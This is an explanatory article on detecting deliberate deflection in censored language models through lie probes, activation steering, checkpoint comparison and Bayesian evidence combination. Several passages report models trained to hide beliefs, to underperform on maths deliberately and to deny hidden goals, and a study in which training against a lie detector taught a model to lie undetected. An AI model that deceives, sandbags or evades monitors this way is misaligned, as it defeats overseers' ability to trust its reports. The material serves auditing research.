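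An investigator could measure the familiarity signal in the model that called Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist. If Liu's name scored no higher than invented Chinese names, the model probably had no information about who he was. A high score would be harder to interpret. Brzezinka points out that a model can register that someone exists without storing any useful facts about them. The investigator would then have to test a specific fact, for example by checking whether the model's activations pick out Charter 08 from a list of similar manifestos.

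## Reading from internal states whether the model treats its statement as false

A model that has the right answer can still give a false one without treating it as false, for example because it is playing a role. A *lie probe* is a classifier that uses the model's activations to estimate whether the model treats what it is saying as false.

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell presented an early version of this approach in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It’s Lying*. They trained a classifier on the activations a model computes while it reads or writes a sentence, to estimate the probability that the sentence is true. But the labels used to train such a probe are based on facts about the world, while an investigator who suspects evasion needs to know whether the model treats its own statement as false.

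### How to train a lie probe

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues developed what is now the standard recipe in 2025, and Casademunt and colleagues followed it closely for their censored models. They gave a model the sentence "The world's largest mammal is the blue whale" twice, once after an instruction to be accurate and once after an instruction to give false information. The sentence is identical both times, so any difference in its activations must come from the instruction. They used 306 such pairs and fitted a logistic regression to the activations, x, from one layer:

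score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Fitting adjusts the weights w and the constant b so that scores are close to 1 after dishonest instructions and close to 0 after honest ones. A w·x + b of 2 gives a score of 0.88, and −2 gives 0.12. In the standard recipe, an answer's score is the average of the scores of its tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

The last step, setting a threshold that flags only 1% of ordinary chat answers, is easy to get wrong. When Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the original probe, they found that the released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of each answer's average. Correcting this lowered the probe's detection rate on a set of role-played lies from 96% to 73.2%. The original threshold was therefore too low and would have flagged more than 1% of ordinary answers.

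### Results on censored answers

Casademunt and colleagues compared their probes with self-grading, in which the model judges its answer as if it were another model's. The probes were about as accurate as self-grading on Qwen3-VL-8B but less accurate on Qwen3-32B. Probes take less compute because the model doesn't have to write out a judgement. The training sentences had nothing to do with Chinese politics, so the researchers take the result as further evidence that these models internally represent whether their censored statements are true. But they chose the wording of the instructions partly by testing it on ten censored questions.

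In October 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on a much larger and more varied set of 163,016 transcripts. In most of them, the user asks about an earlier answer, for example "Did you answer accurately?", and the assistant replies "Yes" or "No". Because the earlier answer may be true or false, either reply can be honest or a lie, so a probe can't succeed just by recognising the word "Yes".

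They used the same idea to score new answers. After a suspect answer, they added a question about whether it was truthful, filled in each reply in turn and subtracted the scores:

contrast = score with "Yes" − score with "No"

Suppose a false answer about Tiananmen scores 0.9 with "Yes" and 0.2 with "No", giving a contrast of 0.7. A true answer might score 0.5 and 0.8, giving −0.3. If the sensitive subject raises an answer's "Yes" and "No" scores equally, the contrast stays the same.

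The researchers tested four kinds of probe on five Qwen3.5 models and Kimi K3, using Casademunt and colleagues' 90 questions. All four kinds reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest, Qwen3.5-2B, where they scored 0.61 to 0.80. A simpler measure, which needs no probe, compares the probabilities the model gives to "No" and "Yes" when asked whether it was truthful. This scored 0.70 to 0.96 on the Qwen models and 1.00 on Kimi K3.

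These scores cover only clear-cut answers. A judge model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated from 0 to 100 its confidence that each answer contained a falsehood. The researchers counted answers above 90 as deceptive and those below 10 as honest, and left out the rest, which made up 81% to 92% of each model's answers. They also excluded refusals. Their probes are not meant to detect statements that are misleading but true, so the results are weak evidence about vague or selective answers.

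The honest answers also came from only 2 to 22 of the questions, depending on the model. If the false answers came mostly from other questions, a probe could score well partly by distinguishing the questions' topics. The contrast score reduces this risk, but comparing true and false answers to the same question would be a better test.

A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee that a threshold set on other data will work. The researchers set a threshold to flag 5% of honest training transcripts and applied it to the "Yes" score alone. On Kimi K3, the two kinds of probe that read the whole final exchange flagged every deceptive answer, while the two that read only the last token flagged 43% and 17%. None of the four flagged an honest answer.

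Both teams compared false answers with true ones, not deflections with honest errors. A probe might also flag an honest guess, so an investigator should run it on errors from matched controls.

### What a probe can learn instead

A probe can fit its training data perfectly without learning anything general. Frank trained probes to distinguish politically sensitive prompts from ordinary ones, using 48 prompts and, for Qwen3-8B, 4,096 activations per prompt. Fitting the labels exactly means solving 48 equations with 4,096 unknown weights, which is almost always possible whatever the labels are. When Frank shuffled the labels, the probe still fitted them with 100% accuracy.

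On prompts left out of training, probes trained on shuffled labels were right about 50% of the time, which is chance, while probes trained on the real labels were right 73% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. In a stricter test, Frank trained probes on five topics and tested them on a sixth, such as Xinjiang. Average accuracy across the held-out topics was between 93.8% and 100% at each model's best layer.

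Frank chose the best layer after seeing the results, which matters for some models. GLM-4-9B scored 94.8% at its best layer but averaged only 78.8% across a band of middle and later layers chosen in advance. An investigator should choose the layer on one set of topics and report the accuracy on another.

Even a probe that passes this test may detect only that a subject is sensitive. Frank's probes read the prompt before the model wrote anything, so they couldn't detect whether the answer was false. Their accuracy was similar for GLM-4-9B, whose answers were nearly neutral, and Qwen3-8B (97.9%), whose answers were close to pure propaganda.

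Probes trained to detect lies can also pick up the wrong signal. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from Orwell's *1984*. They collected 8,916 answers, pairing each character's false answer with the default assistant's true answer to the same question.

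Most earlier probes distinguished true and false answers well when each answer followed the prompt that had produced it. But the prompt alone showed which answers were false, so the researchers also tested the probes with both answers placed after the same character prompt.

Two further tests gave some other reason to prefer the false answer. In one, earlier examples rewarded wrong answers, which made another wrong answer more likely. In the other, the user asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe compared "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. The table shows the AUROC for some of the probes on Llama-3.3-70B. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the probe usually rates the false answer as more honest.

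| What the probe was trained on | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | False answer is likelier | False answer follows the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence, honest or dishonest instruction | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
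| The researchers' new training set | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In ordinary training data, the true answer is usually also the likely one and the one that follows instructions, so a probe can learn any of the three. The new training set separates them by including yes-or-no questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer. As von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge, it is therefore unsurprising that a probe trained on this set scores perfectly on the last two tests. Its score of 0.98 on answers after the same character prompt is more informative, because the training set included no such characters.

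Other misleading signals probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect when the false answer was more likely or followed the instruction, but its AUROC was only 0.17 when both answers followed the same character prompt.

These two confounders can't easily explain why probes succeeded on the censored Qwen3 models. Those models usually write the approved account, and their training presumably rewarded it, so a probe that tracked only likely wording or obedience should have rated that account honest. Style is a more plausible confounder, since the false answers often use official phrases and the true ones tend to name people and dates. An investigator could check for this by testing the probe on true statements written in official language.

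The teams also disagree about what a probe should detect when a model plays a role. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant says when it has no incentive to lie, so a probe should flag the flat-earther. Hollinsworth and colleagues allow that a persona may have its own beliefs, so they don't count it as an error when their probe doesn't flag the free-tier Bird Labs denials. In a censored model, the default assistant itself gives the approved account, so its usual answers can't be the standard for what the model believes.

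### Conflicting results on the same models

Cooney and colleagues trained models to hide something, which makes them a harder test than models told to lie. They kept only the lies where the model's written reasoning showed the belief that its answer denied, and checked whether the belief affected new tasks. The Qwen3.6 models that secretly assumed the user's gender acted on the assumption in 78% of new tasks. Models trained to do badly on maths questions in English reasoned about doing so on 94% of new maths questions.

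Both kinds of probe did much worse on these models than on models that a prompt had told to lie. The table gives medians.

| Probe | Measure | Told to lie | Trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Standard recipe | AUROC | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" | Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| "Did you lie?" | AUROC | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The threshold was part of the problem, since the standard probe still had an AUROC of 0.75 when its accuracy at the chosen threshold was close to chance.

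The two probes also seem to have failed for different reasons. When a prompt told an ordinary model to assume the user's gender and deny it, the standard probe did no better than chance (balanced accuracy 0.50), so it missed this kind of lie even when the model had no special training. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the same test, which suggests that the special training caused its lower accuracy on the trained model.

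Hollinsworth and colleagues then tested their largest kind of probe on seven of these models. Its median AUROC was 0.94, compared with 0.75 for Cooney and colleagues' "Did you lie?" probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe did better on the four models with hidden habits such as inventing citations (0.91 on average versus about 0.74) and on the two gender models (0.95 versus about 0.83), but slightly worse on the maths model (0.70 versus about 0.74).

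Several differences could explain the gap:

- **The probe's design.** The larger probe reads six layers and every token of the final exchange, while the "Did you lie?" probe reads one layer at the yes-or-no reply. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained simple one-layer probes on their own data, the median AUROC was between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on the layer. They attribute at least 0.09 of the 0.19 gap to the design.
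- **The training data.** Cooney and colleagues trained their probe on questions about which country a city is in. The larger probe's training set covers many more kinds of falsehood.
- **The models and questions.** Cooney and colleagues averaged over two versions of Qwen, while Hollinsworth and colleagues used only the newer one. They also used different questions and different honest answers for comparison.
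- **The written reasoning.** In this comparison, the larger probe could read the activations from the model's reasoning, where the model often states its secret outright.

Access to the reasoning may matter most for the gender models. In a separate test, Hollinsworth and colleagues removed the reasoning and added a follow-up question, and the AUROC for those two models was only 0.81 and 0.83. It stayed between 0.90 and 0.94 for the four models with other hidden habits, so access to the reasoning probably doesn't explain the improvement for those four. No experiment has separated the effects of the training data, the questions and the model version.

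In that test, the probe did no better overall than the model's own probabilities for "Yes" and "No". Both had a median AUROC of 0.91 across eight models, including Bird Labs. The probabilities are the simpler measure, so an investigator should try them first.

Both teams' tests may also make detection look easier than it is. Cooney and colleagues point out that researchers can include a lie only if they can show that the model believes otherwise, which is already a form of lie detection. The tests therefore leave out lies that no method can expose.

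### What a silent probe means

A probe that stays below its threshold is weak evidence that a model treats its statement as true. At a threshold that flagged at most 2% of honest denials, Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe caught a median of only 40% of the lies about hidden goals. Suppose half of a model's denials are lies. Among the denials that the probe does not flag, the share of lies is still

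(0.5 × 0.60) / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.98) ≈ 38%

When a probe doesn't flag a statement, it is hard to tell why. For example, the probe caught only 5% of the false denials from the model trained to do badly on English maths. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has this habit when nothing in the conversation brings it up. After they added an example of the model's own deliberately wrong maths, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93.

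The example may have activated the belief, but it also put evidence against the denial into the conversation. Most of the probe's training data consisted of falsehoods that the surrounding conversation contradicted. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the model's earlier denial of the habit was sincere.

A lie probe should also fail to flag a false account that the model has learned, because the model has no truer answer that its statement contradicts. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) created similar cases by training Llama-3.3-70B on 40,000 invented documents that treated a false claim as fact. One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The model then used the false temperature in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven.

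Most of the implanted beliefs survived direct challenges, including a warning that the model had just learned something false. The model's internal representations of these beliefs often resembled those of genuine knowledge. Implanted beliefs that contradicted basic facts, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, were easier to dislodge, and their representations could still be told apart from those of genuine knowledge. When a prompt merely asserted a false claim, the model often acted on it but represented it differently from genuine knowledge.

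If these results carry over to censored subjects, a model trained on a plausible official account of an obscure protest could repeat it without any internal sign of falsehood. A false account of Tiananmen is more likely to produce such a sign if the model has also read many documents that contradict it. But these experiments can't independently confirm that probes read beliefs because, as Smith and colleagues point out, researchers check whether such training has worked with essentially the same methods they would use for any other belief.

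To tell a learned false account from a failed probe, an investigator needs to test the probe on falsehoods from the same model that it should flag. Lies told on instruction are easy to collect, but the results on trained models show that a probe can detect these and still miss other lies. False answers on other censored subjects are a better check, provided that the model gives the truth under neutral elicitation. Suppose the probe flags a model's false answers about Liu Xiaobo, and the model correctly describes his part in Charter 08 under neutral elicitation. If the probe does not flag the same model's account of an obscure protest, and the model gives that account consistently however the question is phrased, a learned false account becomes the more likely explanation.

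## Changing the model to test what causes the answer

A probe can show that a model's activations differ between sensitive and ordinary questions, but not that the difference affects its answers. Frank could tell from the activations of Yi-1.5-9B, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI, whether a question was politically sensitive. Yet the model refused none of the sensitive questions in English and about 6% in Chinese. Frank concludes that Yi's activations distinguish sensitive subjects but that it was never trained to respond to them differently. Refusal rates alone can't establish that, because Yi could slant its answers instead of refusing, and Frank gives no slant score for it. GLM-4-9B is a stronger example, since its activations also marked sensitive subjects and its answers were nearly neutral.

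To test whether an internal signal affects a model's answer, researchers change the signal and see whether the answer changes. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, did this with features in Qwen3-8B. One feature became active on text about Falun Gong, but steering with it had no consistent effect on what the model wrote. Someone who had only observed when the feature was active might have taken it for the cause of the model's evasions.

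### Removing a direction

To find a direction to remove, Frank averaged a model's activations over 24 sensitive questions and subtracted the average over 24 controls. Scaling the result to length 1 gives a direction, v. If h stands for the model's activations at some point, the intervention replaces them with

h′ = h − α (h · v) v

Here h · v measures how far the activations point along v, and α sets the strength. Suppose there are only two activations, h = (5, 5), and v = (0.6, 0.8). Then h · v = 3 + 4 = 7, and at α = 1

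h′ = (5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

The new activations have no component along v, because 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. The components perpendicular to v are unchanged.

At α = 2, the result is (−3.4, −6.2), and its component along v is −7, so the intervention has reversed the signal instead of removing it. Every strength in Frank's main experiment on Qwen3-8B was above 1. If Frank ran the published formula, that experiment shows how the model behaves when pushed hard away from "sensitive", which may differ from how it behaves without the signal.

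Any disturbance might make a model refuse less, so researchers also remove directions that should not matter. Frank used a sentiment direction, a formality direction and a random one. Removing a random direction is a weak control because it changes the activations very little. In a model with 4,096 activations per layer, the component along a random direction is typically only about 1/√4,096, or 1/64, of the activation vector's length. A fair control should move the activations about as far as removing the direction under test does. As with a probe's layer, researchers should choose the strength of the intervention on questions separate from those used for the test.

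### Testing the claims about removal

Frank reports that removing the political direction ended censorship in GLM-4-9B, DeepSeek-R1-7B and Phi-4-mini and let them answer accurately. The evidence is 96 answers, pooled across models and coded by hand. The safety direction in the last column comes from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones.

| Answers, out of 32 | No intervention | Political direction removed | Safety direction removed |
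|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 15 | 17 | 14 |
| Partly factual | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Evasive | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Confabulated | 5 | 4 | 2 |

Two more accurate answers could easily be chance. If the answers are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about −18 to +31 percentage points. Removing the safety direction worked just as well if partly factual answers are included, with 25 such answers against 24. The models had already given 20 accurate or partly factual answers without intervention, so there was little censorship to remove. Four evasive answers remained afterwards.

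Frank also reports that removing the political direction eliminated refusals in every model. But Phi-4-mini had refused only 3 of 48 questions, and DeepSeek-R1 only 2. Removing a sentiment direction at one layer raised Phi-4-mini's refusals from 3 to 7, a larger change than eliminating all three.

The evidence is better for Qwen3-8B, which refused 17 of 72 questions. No control direction changed that count by more than two. A direction built from Tiananmen questions cut refusals on that subject from about 100% to zero, but Frank had also used four of the eight questions to choose the intervention's strength. He repeated the test on ten separate questions to address this, but the model refused none of them even without the intervention, so the repeat could not confirm the effect. A direction built from all eight political topics lowered the refusal rate only from 23.6% to about 18%.

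A follow-up paper, *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026), found that Qwen3-8B's refusals about Tiananmen fell steadily as the intervention got stronger. This is good evidence that the direction influences those refusals. But Tiananmen accounted for 8 of the model's 9 refusals across 120 political questions, so we can infer little about other subjects.

The follow-up also shows why a failed intervention is weak evidence. In Phi-4-mini, Frank identified a component that seemed to help start refusals of harmful requests. Switching it off changed the activity of later components, but the model still refused 32 of 33 requests. Switching off a larger group spread through the model left only 8 refusals. Similarly, a model may have learned to deflect questions about a protest even if one change has no effect on its answers, because other components may still produce the deflection.

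### When the intervention creates the falsehood

After the intervention, Qwen3-8B stopped refusing, but its answers were almost never truthful. When asked about Tiananmen, it described Pearl Harbor. It also substituted the Battle of Waterloo for the Hundred Flowers campaign, a period in the 1950s when Mao invited criticism of the Party.

Frank's text says 72% of answers had a wrong event or date, but the table in the same paper gives 39% for wrong events and 20% for wrong dates, a total of 59%. The 72% figure seems to include another 14% that were generic filler. About 19% of answers were incoherent and 1% were accurate.

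Frank's explanation is that this model's political direction also carries facts about the events, so removing the direction removes the facts too. Another possible explanation is the strength of the intervention. The 96 answers came from a range of strengths, and Frank notes that the model became less coherent at the highest strength.

Under either explanation, Qwen3-8B could still have learned what happened at Tiananmen, and a different intervention suggests that it did. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared the model with Llama-3.1-8B and found a feature in Qwen3-8B that had no direct counterpart in Llama. By default, Qwen3-8B refused a question about Tiananmen Square. The model gave a more truthful answer when they turned the feature down and produced propaganda when they turned it up. But their ratings of 30 prompts measured agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's narratives, so the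 evidence that the answers became more accurate comes from individual examples.

In that experiment, turning the feature down is more informative than turning it up, because it tests whether the model's usual deflection depends on the feature. Turning it up shows only that the feature can produce propaganda. When the researchers did this on questions about other countries, the model started writing about the Chinese Communist Party in those answers too.

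They saw a similar problem with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. When they turned down a feature behind its copyright refusals, the model tried to reproduce texts it would otherwise have refused, but it mostly made them up, and its writing became much less coherent. The model may never have memorised the texts, in which case its refusals had concealed that it didn't know them, or the intervention may have disrupted its recall.

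A false answer after an intervention is therefore poor evidence that the model lacked the information. An investigator can check for damage by asking the altered model about Kent State and other non-sensitive subjects that it described correctly before. A true and specific answer is much more informative. Removing a direction can't add the fact that Liu Xiaobo helped draft Charter 08, so if the altered model reliably produces that fact, it had the information already.

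### Comparing a model before and after training

Training is an intervention too, and many developers publish both a *base model*, which has had only pre-training, and its post-trained version. If the base model describes a protest correctly and the post-trained version doesn't, post-training is the likely cause. If both give the same false account, the model probably learned it from the pre-training text.

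The two versions need the same wording, which is awkward because a base model has not learned to chat. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) studies how Llama-3.1-8B comes to repeat a user's wrong answer. It replaces "I believe the answer is" with a plain statement of the wrong answer for both versions, because a base model has no settled convention about who "I" is.

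The base model already had the mechanism. Post-training left how the model retrieves correct answers almost unchanged but strengthened the components that carry a stated opinion. Deflection might develop the same way, with post-training amplifying something the model learned from its pre-training text.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined where models store facts. The researchers gave a model the false statement "The city of Seattle is in France" and replaced the model's activations at one point with those from the true statement about Paris. If the model then judged the false statement true, that point helped to store the fact. Maps of these points were nearly identical for the base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, with correlations of about 0.98 or higher. A truth probe trained on the base model also worked about as well on the post-trained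 one, but the two models' refusal directions differed.

These results fit the idea that post-training mostly changes how a model uses its facts. But Du and colleagues used simple statements about topics such as cities, numbers and translations, which nobody had trained the models to avoid.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes how researchers trained a Qwen base model to reproduce the post-trained version's activations on harmless text. The match held for other kinds of prompts but broke down on prompts about China-sensitive subjects. A pair of Llama-2 models showed no such gap. This suggests that Qwen's post-training changed how it handles those subjects, but the researchers note that the comparison can't show whether the change was intentional.

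### Forbidden topics and "decensored" models

Developers also *distil* models, which means training one model on another's outputs. DeepSeek distilled R1 into Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model that does not censor Chinese politics. Casademunt and colleagues left the distilled model out of their main tests because it stated falsehoods significantly less often than R1. They suggest that starting from an uncensored model may explain the difference.

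The distilled model did learn to refuse, however. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* reports that the model refused requests in every China-sensitive category the researchers compared, including protests and human rights, while Llama-3.3-70B refused in none. The distilled model probably didn't refuse out of ignorance, because it started from a model that would discuss these subjects. Refusals may therefore pass from model to model more easily than false accounts do, but the two teams used different questions.

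The researchers wanted to find forbidden topics without guessing them in advance. They wrote the start of an answer in which the model lists topics it avoids, then let the model continue the list. The model then wrote six requests about each topic, and the researchers counted a topic as forbidden if the model refused at least half of them. They used each forbidden topic to start another list.

They checked the method on Tulu-3-8B, whose safety training data are public. It found 30 of the 36 topics the developers had trained the model to refuse, according to the paper's table (the abstract says 31). Asking the model directly found 28. But asking the distilled R1 directly revealed none of its China-sensitive topics, which the new method did find. The method detects only refusals, and it can't distinguish those that a developer intended from accidental ones.

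The same researchers tested a version of the distilled R1 that the American company Perplexity had trained further to remove the censorship. At full precision, the model answered questions about Tiananmen. A compressed version, which stored each weight as an 8-bit number to save memory, refused to discuss ten groups of topics that the full-precision version would discuss. Perplexity had evaluated the full-precision version but was serving the compressed one to customers. It had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

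Rounding a model's weights is unlikely to create refusals on exactly the subjects that R1 censors, so the tendency to refuse had probably survived the extra training in a weakened form. An investigator should test the exact version that people use, and shouldn't assume that a model has lost the tendency to deflect because it has stopped deflecting.

### Training against a lie detector

Using a lie detector during training might make a model honest, or it might teach the model to fool the detector. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested when each outcome occurs. They built about 65,000 examples, each with one truthful reply and one that contradicted information in the conversation. In one example, a company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the model can see a log showing that the company's app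 recommended unsuitable content to children.

The detector was a probe trained on 5% of the examples. In the training that followed, the model earned 2 points for a lie the detector missed, 1 point for the truth and −1 for a detected lie. The most rewarding strategy was therefore to lie without triggering the detector.

The outcome depended on three conditions, the first being how many lies the detector caught. Before this training, Llama-3.1-8B lied in about 22% of test answers. After training, it lied in 8% when the detector caught 95% of lies, and in 93% when the detector caught 57%.

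The amount of exploration also mattered. Those two results come from GRPO, in which the model tries its own answers and learns from their scores, so it can discover lies that the detector misses. Under DPO, in which the model learns from a fixed set of paired answers, it lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates.

The last condition was how heavily training penalised the model for drifting from a reference version that was mostly honest. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty pushed the rate of deception towards zero. With a weak penalty, about 90% of answers were lies that the detector missed. At a very weak penalty, every answer followed a template that began "[Responding with caution] Initial reports suggest". Cautious wording can therefore result from training against a detector, as well as from uncertainty or a sensitive subject.

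If a developer has trained a model against a probe, a low score on that probe or a similar one is much weaker evidence of honesty. Many of the evasive model's lies scored well above honest answers but stayed under the threshold, so a lower threshold would catch more of them but also raise more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping a separate monitor that isn't used in training. Their detector had to catch lies about information in the conversation, and a developer might need a very different hit rate for lies about facts the model remembers, such as why the authorities detained Liu Xiaobo.

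## Combining the tests into a verdict

No single test can identify the cause of a false answer, so an investigator has to combine the tests. The table shows the pattern of results each cause should produce if they work as intended.

| Test | Ignorance | Slip | Learned deflection | Learned false account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral elicitation | Still wrong | Usually right | Right | The same falsehood |
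| Matched controls | Wrong about as often | Wrong about as often | Wrong less often | Wrong less often |
| Reasoning before answering | Little change | Fewer errors | Little change | Little change |
| Grading its own answer | Often unsure | Often marks it false | Often marks it false | Marks it true |
| Recognition score | No option stands out | The true option stands out | The true option stands out | The false option stands out |
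| Lie probe | Not yet known | Not yet known | Flags the answer | Does not flag it |
| Model before post-training | Also wrong | Right about as often | Right more often | Depends on which stage taught the falsehood |

A slip and a mild deflection can look identical in a single answer. In both cases, the model knows the fact, usually gives it when asked again and may recognise its own mistake. Telling them apart requires matched controls and many questions. Suppose that, among questions whose answers it knows, a model gets 12% of the sensitive ones and 10% of the controls wrong. An investigator would need about 1,900 questions of each kind for the margin of error to be as small as that gap. They could then say that about one in six errors on the sensitive questions was probably a deflection, but they could not identify which errors those were.

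When a model keeps repeating one falsehood, it may have learned that account in training, or it may know nothing about the event and produce the same guess each time. No test yet separates these two cases. Neutral elicitation can't, because the model has no true answer to reveal in either case. Finding the same account in the training data would make the first explanation more likely, but few outsiders can see those data.

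### Base rates

The probability that a flagged answer is a deflection depends on the *base rate*, here the share of the model's false answers that are deflections. Suppose a detector catches 60% of deflections and wrongly flags 5% of honest errors. If a fifth of false answers are deflections, 75% of its flags are correct, but that falls to 39% if only a twentieth are.

Odds show where these figures come from and make it easy to combine several tests. The *likelihood ratio* is the share of deflections that produce a result divided by the share of honest errors that produce it, here 0.60/0.05 = 12. Then

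odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

If a fifth of false answers are deflections, multiplying the odds that a false answer is a deflection by 12 raises them from 1:4 to 12:4, a probability of 75%. If a twentieth are, the odds rise from 1:19 to 12:19, a probability of 39%.

When Srivastav and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on a set of answers, half of which were overcautious, 82% of the answers it flagged as overcautious really were. With the same error rates, only about 19% of its flags would be right if one answer in 20 were overcautious.

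*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting unethical actions, calls a monitor informative only if it misses at most 25% of cases and at least 70% of its flags are right at a base rate of 8%. To meet this standard, a monitor that misses 25% of cases can wrongly flag no more than about 3% of innocent ones.

### A worked case

The figures in this example are invented. An investigator asks a model why the authorities detained Liu Xiaobo in 2008, and it replies that he had organised a strike at a car factory. The model gets 400 of 1,000 sensitive questions wrong, compared with 320 of 1,000 matched control questions. If honest errors are equally common in both groups, about 320 of the 400 wrong answers are honest errors and 80 are deflections. The base rate of deflection among wrong answers to sensitive questions is therefore a fifth, so the starting odds that this answer is a deflection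 are 1:4.

The investigator then asks about the detention in ten neutral wordings, and the model mentions Charter 08 every time. It also grades its original answer as false, and a lie probe flags that answer. The investigator has estimated how often each result occurs by running the tests on other answers whose causes they know.

| Result | Among deflections | Among honest errors | Likelihood ratio | Odds of deflection | Probability |
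|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | – | – | 1:4 | 20% |
| Passes the neutral knowledge check | 80% | 20% | 4 | 1:1 | 50% |
| Grades its answer false | 80% | 40% | 2 | 2:1 | 67% |
| Triggers the probe | 60% | 5% | 12 | 24:1 | 96% |

The rates in the last two rows have to come from answers that also passed the knowledge check. Most honest errors among those answers are slips, and a probe may produce different results on slips than on guesses.

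The final 96% assumes that self-grading and the probe are independent. If instead the probe flags only answers that the model also grades false, both results occur together in 60% of deflections and 5% of honest errors, so the combined likelihood ratio is 12 rather than 24. Self-grading then adds nothing to the probe's result, and the probability of deflection is 92%. The investigator should measure how often the results occur together to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

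The starting odds are also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the eight-point gap runs from about 4 to 12 points, so the base rate could be anywhere from 10% to 30%. With the combined ratio of 12, the final probability could be between 84% and 95%.

*What should a forensic practitioner's likelihood ratio be?* argues that forensic practitioners should estimate these ratios from data and report how precise the estimates are, instead of using personal probabilities. If the probe's 5% came from one flag among 20 honest errors, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 25%, which would lower the ratio to 2.4 and the probability of deflection to 71%.

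The calculation also leaves out the possibility that the model learned false accounts, which could explain some of the extra errors on sensitive questions. This probably doesn't explain this answer, because the model reliably mentions Charter 08.

### Tests that share a judge or a question set

Tests can also overlap because researchers measured their accuracy on the same data. Casademunt and colleagues, for example, measured the accuracy of both self-grading and probes against Gemini 3 Flash's grades for the same 90 questions. If Gemini tended to wrongly grade official phrasing as false, any method that recognised official phrasing would look more accurate than it was. Agreement between two such methods would add little to the evidence from one.

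Using more judges helps less than it seems to. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had five small models, each with two different prompts, pick the better of two answers. They treated these as ten judges and found an average correlation of 0.206 between their errors. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5

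independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Together, they were worth only about 1.4 independent judges.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models on whether one sentence follows from another. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while judges with the same accuracy but independent errors would have been right 99.99% of the time. Neither experiment covered censored subjects, where the models' errors could overlap more or less.

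An investigator should therefore count each question once instead of counting every vote on it separately. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, one system looked significantly better only when they counted every vote separately. It also helps to use different questions and judges for different tests, and to have people check a sample of the labels.

### What each level of access allows

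*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) classifies investigations by what the investigator can access. An outside regulator typically sees only a model's inputs and outputs. A company that deploys another developer's model also has the logs and hidden instructions. The developer has the weights, the training data and *checkpoints* (copies of the model saved during training). When a developer publishes the weights, outsiders can study them too.

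An investigator who sees only a system's answers can show that the model has learned a fact about a sensitive subject, avoids stating it, and does better on matched controls. This is good evidence that the system deflects, but a filter outside the model may be responsible. If the system never gives the true answer, the investigator can't tell whether the model hasn't learned the fact or the system always deflects.

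An investigator with the weights can run the model without the provider's filters, read its activations and retrain it. They can also search for sensitive subjects without guessing them in advance. For example, the activation matching in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* can rank prompts by how poorly the activations match. For Qwen2.5, the censorship-related groups among 518 groups of prompts ranked higher than chance would predict.

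Access to the weights still doesn't allow confident claims about what a model believes. Cooney and colleagues think lie detectors could be useful as one auditing tool among several. But they think current detectors are far from able to justify, for example, 95% confidence that a model does not believe it has a certain goal.

Earlier checkpoints can show when a behaviour appeared. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) lists OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 as model families with public checkpoints from several stages of training. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) compares four OLMo 3 checkpoints on questions that contain a hint. Training on example answers made the model follow hints most often, but also made it most open about doing so. Training on preferences between answers then made it follow hints less often and conceal their influence more.

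An investigator could ask each checkpoint the same question about a protest. If the model stops giving the true answer after one training stage, the data from that stage may show why.

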